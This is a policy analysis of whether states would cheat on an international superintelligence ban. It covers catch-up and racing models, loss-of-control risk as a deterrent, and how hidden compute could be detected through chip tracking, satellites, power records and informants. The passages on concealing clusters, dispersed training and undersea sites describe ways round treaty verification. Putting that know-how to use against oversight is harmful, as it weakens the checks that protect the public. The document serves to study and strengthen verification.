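In a race, a program with a tiny fraction of the leader's chips falls further behind every month, but if the leader stops, the program can catch up just by continuing its work. A 400-to-one advantage in chips therefore protects a complying state less than it appears to.

The economist Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that how long a stopped leader stays ahead depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Some comes from the follower's own research, and the rest comes from diffusion, which is the follower picking up knowledge the leader developed. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to pick up, and it stops when the gap closes.

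In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / d months, where u = dG / a.

The ratio u compares the follower's two sources of progress when the halt begins, its own work and the leader's. The more the follower relied on the leader, the longer it takes to make the remaining progress alone.

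A follower that has kept pace six months behind would catch a halted leader in six months if all its progress came from its own research. Gan instead assumes that it would need 12 months, a judgment he takes from the AI Futures Project, and calculates that diffusion must then supply about 80 percent of its initial progress. Such a follower at first closes about 17 percent of the original gap each month, but slows to about 3 percent by the end. It closes nearly 70 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

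The 12 months are therefore an input to the model, not evidence about China. The model is more useful for showing what would change the catch-up time. In its fuller version, where AI speeds up research and computing capacity keeps growing, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. So a complying state can protect itself to some extent by guarding its laboratories' secrets, which no ban would forbid.

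Gan models a whole country racing openly, but his equation for a follower that learns nothing from the leader also gives a rough idea of how a smaller, hidden program would do. He assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a program with one four-hundredth of the leader's chips works at one-twentieth of the leader's speed. The table shows how long a program six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The last column repeats the calculation for a program that can never add chips.

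| Secret program's computing power, compared with the leader's | Its chips double every six months | Its chips never increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 months | 5 months |
| 1.7% | 20 months | 3.2 years |
| 0.25% | 33 months | 8.5 years |

The middle row matches the research capacity of Gan's follower, which needs only 12 months because it also learns from the leader. For a hidden program, the last column is probably closer to the truth, since smuggling in twice as many chips every six months would soon expose it. On these assumptions, a program the size of the one in Plan A could take most of a decade to catch up. That estimate depends on the square root, a six-month lead and no leaks, and a stolen copy of the leader's best model would close most of the gap in a day.

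Even a rival that catches up by cheating may not win. Gan simulates a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The follower passes the stopped leader, but the leader is still first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader has been adding chips for three years and can restart with 64 times as much computing power. A ban that capped chip production would prevent much of the leader's rapid progress after the pause, though it would hold back an honest follower too.

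Falling behind temporarily is a disaster only if the cheater can use its lead to do something decisive. If a somewhat better AI were enough to disable the leader's data centers, the leader in this simulation would never get to restart. But if dominance required a finished superintelligence, the leader would have lost nothing permanent. In analyzing how much monitoring a treaty needs, Gan assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

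Only the country that is ahead has time to recover, too. If the United States leads by six months and China cheats, American leaders have some months to find out and restart. If the United States cheats, China starts from behind and the gap widens from the first day. If the two countries are level, the one that cheats takes the lead immediately. China therefore has more to lose by complying while its rival cheats, so an American argument that a secret program would be too slow to matter will not reassure Beijing.

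### The danger both sides share

Gan also simulates the chance of a catastrophe, by which he means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The chance is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan set up the model so that a single country developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, again following a judgment by the AI Futures Project.

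The difference between 29 and 27 percent is surprisingly small. A leader whose rival cheats from the first day, and who takes a year to find out and restart, is in much the same position as one that paused alone. In the simulation, it faces far less danger than if it had raced from the start. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months, but two years of mutual restraint cut the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, and three years cut it to 2.3 percent.

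These results depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's program, for example by some defensive intervention. If instead both programs run to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent if only the leader pauses, so pausing alone achieves little. But a country that could shut down a rival's superintelligence program without the rival's consent would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. The simulation is therefore reassuring about catastrophe only if the winner gains the kind of power that gives states reason to fear losing.

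## Does the danger of losing control remove the reason to cheat?

The president has so far feared a Chinese superintelligence that does what Beijing wants, but the Chinese army might be unable to control what it builds. Winning the race could then be as disastrous for China as losing it. Scher (2025), one of the draft treaty's researchers, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A bomb gives its owner an advantage over opponents, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. If Chinese leaders know this, they have no reason to cheat, and the president has less reason to worry about the army base.

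This reply does not depend on Chinese goodwill or good inspectors. But governments sometimes take terrible risks because they think the alternative is worse. The first formal model of an AI race shows how that can happen.

### Racing toward a known danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

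Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own skill or the other's, and dropping all precautions gives a team just enough of an advantage to make up for the largest possible difference in skill. If enmity is 0.5, both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. If enmity is 1, both take half of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Both teams fully understand the danger. They accept even odds of disaster because, at an enmity of 1, a rival's success would be just as bad. Danger alone therefore doesn't stop a race. The outcome depends on how much worse a disaster would be than defeat. At an enmity of 0.5, defeat is only half as bad for a team as a disaster, and in this example that is enough to make both teams take full precautions.

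Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the danger. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own skill, or if every team knows every other team's skill as well. When skills are public, the best team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

### The Manhattan Trap

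In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman made the fullest case that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, rather than trying to predict how powerful or dangerous superintelligence would be. The first is that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect three dangers.

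The first is war. A rival that expected an American superintelligence to disarm it might attack American data centers and chip factories before the program was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The rival might hold back if it did not grasp what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It might also hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Finally, it might not know how far the program had got. Cheating would depend on this kind of secrecy, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a program could hide its buildings, power use and supply chains. Spies could also steal the research and let the rival keep up, while a program that kept them out would give the rival more reason to attack.

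The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that the race's supporters should worry about it more than other people do. A system that could defeat a superpower's military could also defeat the military of the country that built it. The system would also probably have to improve very suddenly to give that country a decisive advantage before others caught up or intervened. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to develop new ones.

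The last danger is that power becomes concentrated at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American program meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States, especially if the program was secret and hurried.

The argument about sudden improvement is weaker for a state that cheats on a ban than for one in a race. If its rival has stopped, the cheating state can pull ahead slowly and spend some of its time on safety. It would still have to hurry if it expected inspectors to find its secret program.

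Katzke and Futerman conclude that these dangers put states in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) By the threshold formula given earlier, such a state should comply unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival is cheating.

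That is very reassuring, but it depends on the payoff of 0 for being overtaken. If the rival would gain a decisive military advantage, being overtaken could be far worse than that. A payoff of −100 would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But an open race could also end in war or an uncontrollable AI, so its payoff should fall too, which would push the threshold back up.

In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would then build, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if it thought there was only a 5 percent chance that China would build, it would comply with the ban.

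### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel and colleagues worked out how much a state has to fear losing control before it prefers to stop. In their model, the chances of winning discussed earlier depend on the capability gap (the front-runner's lead over the laggard) and on technological uncertainty. The stakes depend on two more variables. One is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The other is K, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, which can be greater than anything a state could gain by winning.

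Both states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and no chance if it paused to work on safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −K. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0, so one unit is the difference between dominating the rival and being dominated by it. If K is 3, losing control is three units worse than being dominated. Armstrong and colleagues' case with an enmity of 1 corresponds to a K of 0.

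The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates for human extinction are around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys are a rough basis for the figure because general forecasts about AI don't measure how much danger racing adds.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible results, which they call worlds. In "preemption", both states race. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In "trust", each pauses only if it expects the other to. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable.

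| Front-runner's chance of winning if both race | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | K below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | K below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | K below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

Preemption is most likely when the race is close, because either state can hope to win by cutting corners. At exact parity, a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower K than with a modest lead, but it depends on trust until K reaches 8.9. A front-runner with a big lead is willing to pause even if the laggard races, but the laggard may see that pause as its only chance to win. The president fears this outcome, in which he keeps to the ban and China does not.

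Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less. At parity, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the K needed for a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. The thresholds follow from the paper's assumptions, so anyone who doubts the thresholds would have to dispute the assumptions.

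One of them, that a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence safely, makes a large difference to a ban. The laggard in the last row has only a 12 percent chance of being that state, so it gives up little by racing. A ban that nobody wins would be worth more to it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that China will see an enforced tie as a gain for this reason. If a tie is worth 0.5 to each side and the rest of the model stays the same, the laggard in the last row never cheats. The front-runner, which gives up more by accepting a tie, is then tempted to cheat unless K is above about 2.2.

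### What a government would have to believe

The model also allows a state that pauses to beat one that races. Suppose instead that a state that cheats alone always builds superintelligence first, that two equal states have even chances in an open race, and that a ban that both keep is worth 0.5 to each. Let K be 10, and keep the 15 percent risk.

Cheating alone is then worth 0.85 − 1.5, or −0.65, which is much worse than keeping the ban. An open race is worth −1.075 and being overtaken −1.5. The chance of catastrophe lowers both values by the same amount, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone whether or not the state had its own program. The state should comply unless it thinks its rival is more than 73 percent likely to be cheating.

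That figure depends heavily on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is.

| Chance of catastrophe, as the government sees it | How likely cheating by the rival must be before the government builds |
|---|---|
| 1% | It builds even if the rival complies |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 95% |

If the president sees a 5 percent chance that the rival has a secret program, he should comply if he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent or more, but build if he puts it at 1 percent. These figures assume that a second program adds no danger of its own. If it does, the case for complying is stronger.

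Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe the danger is far greater than any figure in the table. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no government would cheat if it understood the threat, because superintelligence would kill everyone, including the cheater. They say people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that a government that saw those odds might be reckless enough to try, so they want monitoring and enforcement.

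In the example above, a government that saw a 5 percent danger would still comply with the ban if it was confident enough that its rival was complying. But with a K of 8 instead of 10, it would cheat even if it knew that its rival was complying. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is therefore persuasive about governments that share their view of the danger, but it has little bearing on other governments.

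They also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it knows nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea broke international law to build them. Building superintelligence is itself the suicidal step, so the comparison supports their argument only if a government fears building superintelligence as much as North Korea fears using its bombs.

A government cannot see what its rival believes. Roussel and colleagues treat K as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to later research. The president may be convinced that superintelligence is deadly and still fear that Chinese leaders put the danger at 1 percent. Warnings from Beijing would not prove otherwise, because a government that planned to cheat would also want its rival to take the danger seriously and stop.

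Signing the ban would not show that a government fears losing control enough to keep it, either. In the example, a government that sees a 1 percent danger values cheating alone at 0.89, a kept ban at 0.5 and an open race at about 0.4. It would sign the ban because it prefers a kept ban to a race, then break it because it prefers cheating alone to both. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter similarly argued that if each side could run superintelligences without the other's knowledge, a government would have to be much more convinced of the danger to refrain than it was when it signed the deal.

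### Cheating a little

A government that would never risk building superintelligence might still build an AI slightly more capable than the ban allows. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that fear of AI would lead states to agree on a lower cap, but each would still gain by going a little above it.

A state is tempted to cheat because it keeps the whole advantage but shares the danger with its rival. With a K of 10, a catastrophe is 10.5 units worse than a kept ban. If a small violation raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each state's expected loss from the added danger is about 0.01 units. An advantage worth 0.02 units is then enough to make cheating worthwhile. The rival loses the 0.02 units and also bears the added danger.

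How much a state gains from a small violation depends on where the limit is. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states may keep running existing models, many of which were trained with far more computing than the new limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A new model slightly over the limit would probably be worse than those, so a cheater would gain almost nothing from it. Training the best existing model further would be more tempting, because even a small improvement could take it beyond anything the rival had. Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, where a slightly better AI might be worth a great deal.

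A small violation may also grow. Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the driver gets closer every second without knowing where the edge is. A cautious government would stop well short, but one that had gone further several times without disaster might become more confident about doing so again. Scher also expects that the United States and China might both "siphon a bit off" before inspectors registered their chips. A few chips hidden for a small violation could later be used in a much larger one.

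I think this objection shows that some cheating is likely even between governments that fear superintelligence, but it is a much weaker reason to start a rival program. A slightly better Chinese model would not by itself let China dominate anyone, so the president could respond with sanctions or a similar violation of his own. He would have to treat it as an emergency only if it brought China close to a breakout.

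### When leaders gain and citizens lose

In the models, each state acts as one person. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power among the dangers of a race because it could destroy a country's democracy, but whoever gained that power might welcome it.

Suppose controlling a superintelligence at home is worth an extra half unit to the leader who orders the program, so that a safe win is worth 1.5 to him. With a K of 10 and a 5 percent danger, he should cheat even if the rival complies, whereas his country should cheat only if the chance that the rival is cheating exceeds 9.5 percent. If he puts the danger at 15 percent, then even with the extra half unit he should cheat only if that chance exceeds 53 percent. Ambition therefore makes the most difference to a leader who thinks the danger is modest.

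A leader who wants to stay in power also has a reason to avoid a secret program, since the scientists or officers who ran it might use it against him. This could worry Xi as much as an American president. Elections create a different problem. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party is also competing to stay in office, which can favor short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest.

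### What do Washington and Beijing believe?

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll that year in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results, and the next month 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI.

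This shows that the danger has become a respectable subject for governments, but most of the evidence is Western and more than two years old, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. A voter or minister can also worry about extinction without having decided how much risk of it to accept to avoid Chinese dominance.

More recent evidence from Washington is mixed. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* listed keeping human judgment in control among the aims of the talks in November. But at the APEC summit that month, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump called the technology "almost completely good," with "some bad elements" that people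 had to watch. Since his administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, he may not have been judging the systems that a ban would forbid. Still, he sounded more like someone who considers the risk manageable than someone who thinks building superintelligence is suicide.

Others in the United States are more worried. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for a ban, but neither she nor Wang would decide whether to start a secret program.

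Xi has warned publicly about a loss of control, which Trump rarely does, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what he says in private. Kitsch Liao, an associate director at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. An army can want faster decisions and still fear superintelligence. The understanding on human control of military decisions is little better as evidence of what leaders fear, because it concerns commanders who rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and a government can object to that without believing that superintelligence would escape its builders' control.

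None of this evidence shows whether a government puts the danger at 1 percent or 10 percent. In the example above, a government that puts it at 1 percent would cheat even if it knew its rival was honest, while one that puts it at 10 percent would keep the ban even if it thought there was a 50 percent chance its rival was cheating.

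## Could a hidden program be found?

The American president may be able to detect a large secret program in China, even though he can't see what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence. Such a program needs chips, power, cooling, buildings, suppliers and staff, and any of these could reveal it.

A cluster at the army base would be fairly hard to detect. If it has 5,000 H100s, it draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that is too little to expose a secret site reliably, since about 500 data centers around the world can draw more than 10 megawatts. They think a government that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of this size, so they would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for suspicious buildings.

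### Counting the chips

AI chips are easier to track than most things a treaty might forbid, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to last for some years.

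Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center, count the chips there and install cameras to make sure they stay. Future chips might also report their location by timing how quickly they exchange messages with servers in known places, although engineers would first have to secure them against government tampering. If this tracking works, a hidden program would have to rely mostly on chips made before the ban. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and China's count of its own chips would reassure Washington only if foreigners could verify it.

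Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million existing chips at most. They start from data by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

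A million chips is about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the 1.5 percent that the AI Futures Project expects to go untraced in its scenario. Some of the gap is probably because Epoch AI relies largely on public information, while the AI Futures Project assumes a competent government investigation with years to work.

The limit is also less certain than it sounds, because a chip's owner can be known even when its location isn't. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites. The other owners would still have to show inspectors the chips listed in their records. However, the missing million is probably spread among many owners in many countries, so one government is unlikely to control most of it.

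Chip accounting has an advantage over other methods because most of the work comes at the start. If inspectors can account for every new chip, they only have to find the old ones. A hidden stock then can't grow, and it presumably shrinks as chips fail and the cheat struggles to replace them.

### Power, heat and construction

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the host country's permission. How much it reveals depends on the size of the site. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, except for the power needed by 100,000 H100s, which comes from Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

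| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | If nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Satellites should find it |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Satellites should usually find it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to find |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive outward sign |

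A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because it produces a lot of heat for its size. It fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like an ordinary supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

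The best test of satellite detection used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in images. The program found every data center in its test set with more than 10 megawatts of capacity and missed all four smaller ones. That is very little data, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state tries hard to conceal a site, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

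Electricity records offer another clue, because an AI data center uses power almost constantly, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines run almost constantly too, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. A data center drawing 1 megawatt also resembles hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and for one drawing 0.1 megawatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. A cheating government could also stop utilities from sharing their records. Power data is therefore most useful in combination with satellite images. A building that looks ordinary but uses a suspicious amount of power deserves a closer look.

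These physical signs get weaker as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 15 percent as much power after four years. But a hidden program would benefit only if it could get the newer chips, and a working ban would leave it with old ones.

Construction can expose a site before it starts running. Satellite images can show the building going up, and data centers contain many specialized parts besides chips, so suppliers' records and public statements may show where those parts went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and supplier records as supplements to stronger checks because a determined state could get around them. Doing so would usually cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal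 the site. But if the site was finished before the ban, observers would have no construction to watch.

A finished site still needs maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Keeping a cluster like that running takes technicians and spare parts, which means regular traffic in and out.

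### People who may talk

Large AI models have needed large teams. Developers listed 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many others who could expose a secret program, such as the workers who build and maintain the data centers.

Governments have three main ways to learn what people involved in a hidden program know. They can encourage whistleblowers, interview staff, or use spies and intercepted communications. Whistleblowers may need a strong incentive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.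 In an interview, someone might reveal a program by accident, since it's hard for a large group to keep a false story consistent. Spying and interception don't require the suspected government's cooperation.

A hidden program is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing it. The chance of exposure within a year would be 5 percent for a team of 50, 25 percent for a team the size of GPT-4's, and 71 percent for one the size of Gemini's.

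A secret program would choose its staff more carefully than an AI company does, and watch them more closely. An engineer on a closed military base probably also risks more by talking than one at a private company. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear for reasons like these. They also expect AI to take over some of the work, so future programs may need fewer people. Even then, a program would probably have leaders and people who build and maintain its data centers.

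### How the checks add up

Because each kind of evidence has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to intercept the data they exchange and the other to measure things like their power use. The last three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They intend each layer to catch every kind of violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

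Even mediocre checks can be useful in combination if they are independent. If three independent methods each have a 26 percent chance of exposing a program within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 percent. But if the methods always fail together, the chance stays at 26 percent. A small, loyal and closely watched staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at once, so these three methods are less independent of each other than of a chip count or a satellite image.

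The devices attached to registered chips can't directly observe an unregistered site, but they can show that the registered chips are still where they should be, which limits what a hidden site can use. Many of these devices need years of development before they could resist a determined government, whereas Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation.

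Baker and colleagues divide verification into smaller tasks, such as confirming that reports about known data centers are accurate and that no unreported ones exist. A rational cheat will pick the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the whole system is only about as good as its performance on its weakest task. Perfect cameras in every registered data center wouldn't help the president find an unregistered computer on the army base.

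Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail first. They reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that these focus more on controlling registered chips than on finding hidden ones or keeping new ones from being diverted. All three tasks get harder as dangerous AI needs less computing, but controlling registered chips and new production gets harder more slowly than finding hidden sites, because inspectors already know those chips exist.

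### Where detection is weakest

Satellites and electricity records are almost useless for finding a site at the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s, so enforcement depends on counting chips and on informants. A single site that small could do little, but a state might network many such sites to train one model.

Scher and Thiergart expect this dispersed training to become practical. They think a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it, even at a 30 percent higher cost. Inspectors could then no longer concentrate on the largest data centers. Tracking the chips would still work, because a dispersed program needs at least as many of them as a concentrated one.

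The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft treaty originated, later decided that the draft had not dealt with this danger well enough. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of training across many small sites. In response to the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the existing limit on computing capacity, so a cluster with more memory than 16 H100s must also register. MIRI estimates that the added limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

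That conclusion is plausible for a very large program. Plan A's hidden program, with its 500,000 H100-equivalents, would need more than 31,000 sites of the largest size allowed without registration. But a program with a hundredth as many chips would need only about 300 sites, and would have far fewer technicians who could reveal it. The simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI relies partly on challenge inspections, which the draft would let China block on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can't refuse such an inspection, but according to Scher no member has ever requested one.

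Unusual locations seem to be less of a concern for a treaty's inspectors than ordinary-looking ones. Teague and colleagues found that a working data center on the seabed would be hard to identify with satellites, heat sensors or microphones. Building and maintaining it would be much easier to notice, because the work requires specialized shipyards and vessels. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and fewer can lay the power cables that a large site would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could build such a site but would probably find it easier to cheat on land.

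Research is harder to detect than any of these sites. Scher cites Barnett's study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At the speed that the draft treaty's researchers assume, eight H100s would perform that many operations in about a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size, so he regards them as effectively undetectable.

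A secret group with better algorithms would still need chips to train a model, however. It would eventually need more chips to test its ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. If the group used registered data centers for these tests, inspectors who reviewed the training code might notice unpublished methods. They couldn't do so if the group had a large enough data center of its own.

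It also helps that few people can do this research. Scher's rough estimate is tens of thousands worldwide, and he guesses that making the work illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. He calls that guess speculative, and it applies more to companies and academics than to a government program, whose researchers would be following orders.

AI that can do research by itself would remove much of this protection. A secret program needs both experts and chips today, but with such AI it would need only the chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a ban on research, especially if AI reaches this level before the ban begins.

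### What silence tells a worried state

If American intelligence and the treaty's inspectors search for a year and find nothing, the president should become less suspicious. How much less depends on how likely they were to find a program if one existed.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival government has a secret program, and searchers have a 60 percent chance each year of finding such a program if it exists. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 100 secret programs and 900 honest governments. After a year, the searchers would have found 60 of the programs, leaving 40. If they have found nothing on this rival, the chance that it has a program is 40 out of 940, or about 4.3 percent. After a second year without a discovery, 16 programs would remain hidden, and the chance would be 16 out of 916, or about 1.7 percent.

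In general, if p is the original suspicion and d is the yearly chance of discovery, the suspicion after n years without a finding is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p).

The table shows how an initial suspicion of 10 percent changes for different values of d.

| Yearly chance of discovery | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 60% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
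| 30% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.2% |

These changes can affect the president's decision. In the earlier example where being overtaken had a payoff of −100, he should build if his suspicion was above 1.9 percent. With a 60 percent chance of detection, two years without detecting a program would bring his suspicion just below that threshold, but with a 10 percent chance, it would still be far above the threshold after five years.

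The calculation assumes that each year gives the searchers an independent chance of finding the program. But a program that survives the first year is more likely to be well hidden. In the extreme case, the searchers would find 60 percent of possible programs in the first year and never find the others. The president's suspicion would then drop to 4.3 percent and stay there. The truth is probably between these two cases, so the second quiet year should reassure him less than the calculation implies.

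Another assumption is that there are no false alarms. If the searchers wrongly accused an honest government 10 percent of the time, a quiet year would still lower his suspicion to 4.7 percent, almost the same as with no false alarms. But an alarm would be much weaker evidence. Out of 1,000 cases, 60 alarms would be correct and 90 would be false, so the chance of a real program after an alarm would be only 40 percent.

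The formula also assumes that an honest government never starts cheating later. If an honest government has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, the suspicion that it is cheating levels off at about 1.4 percent.

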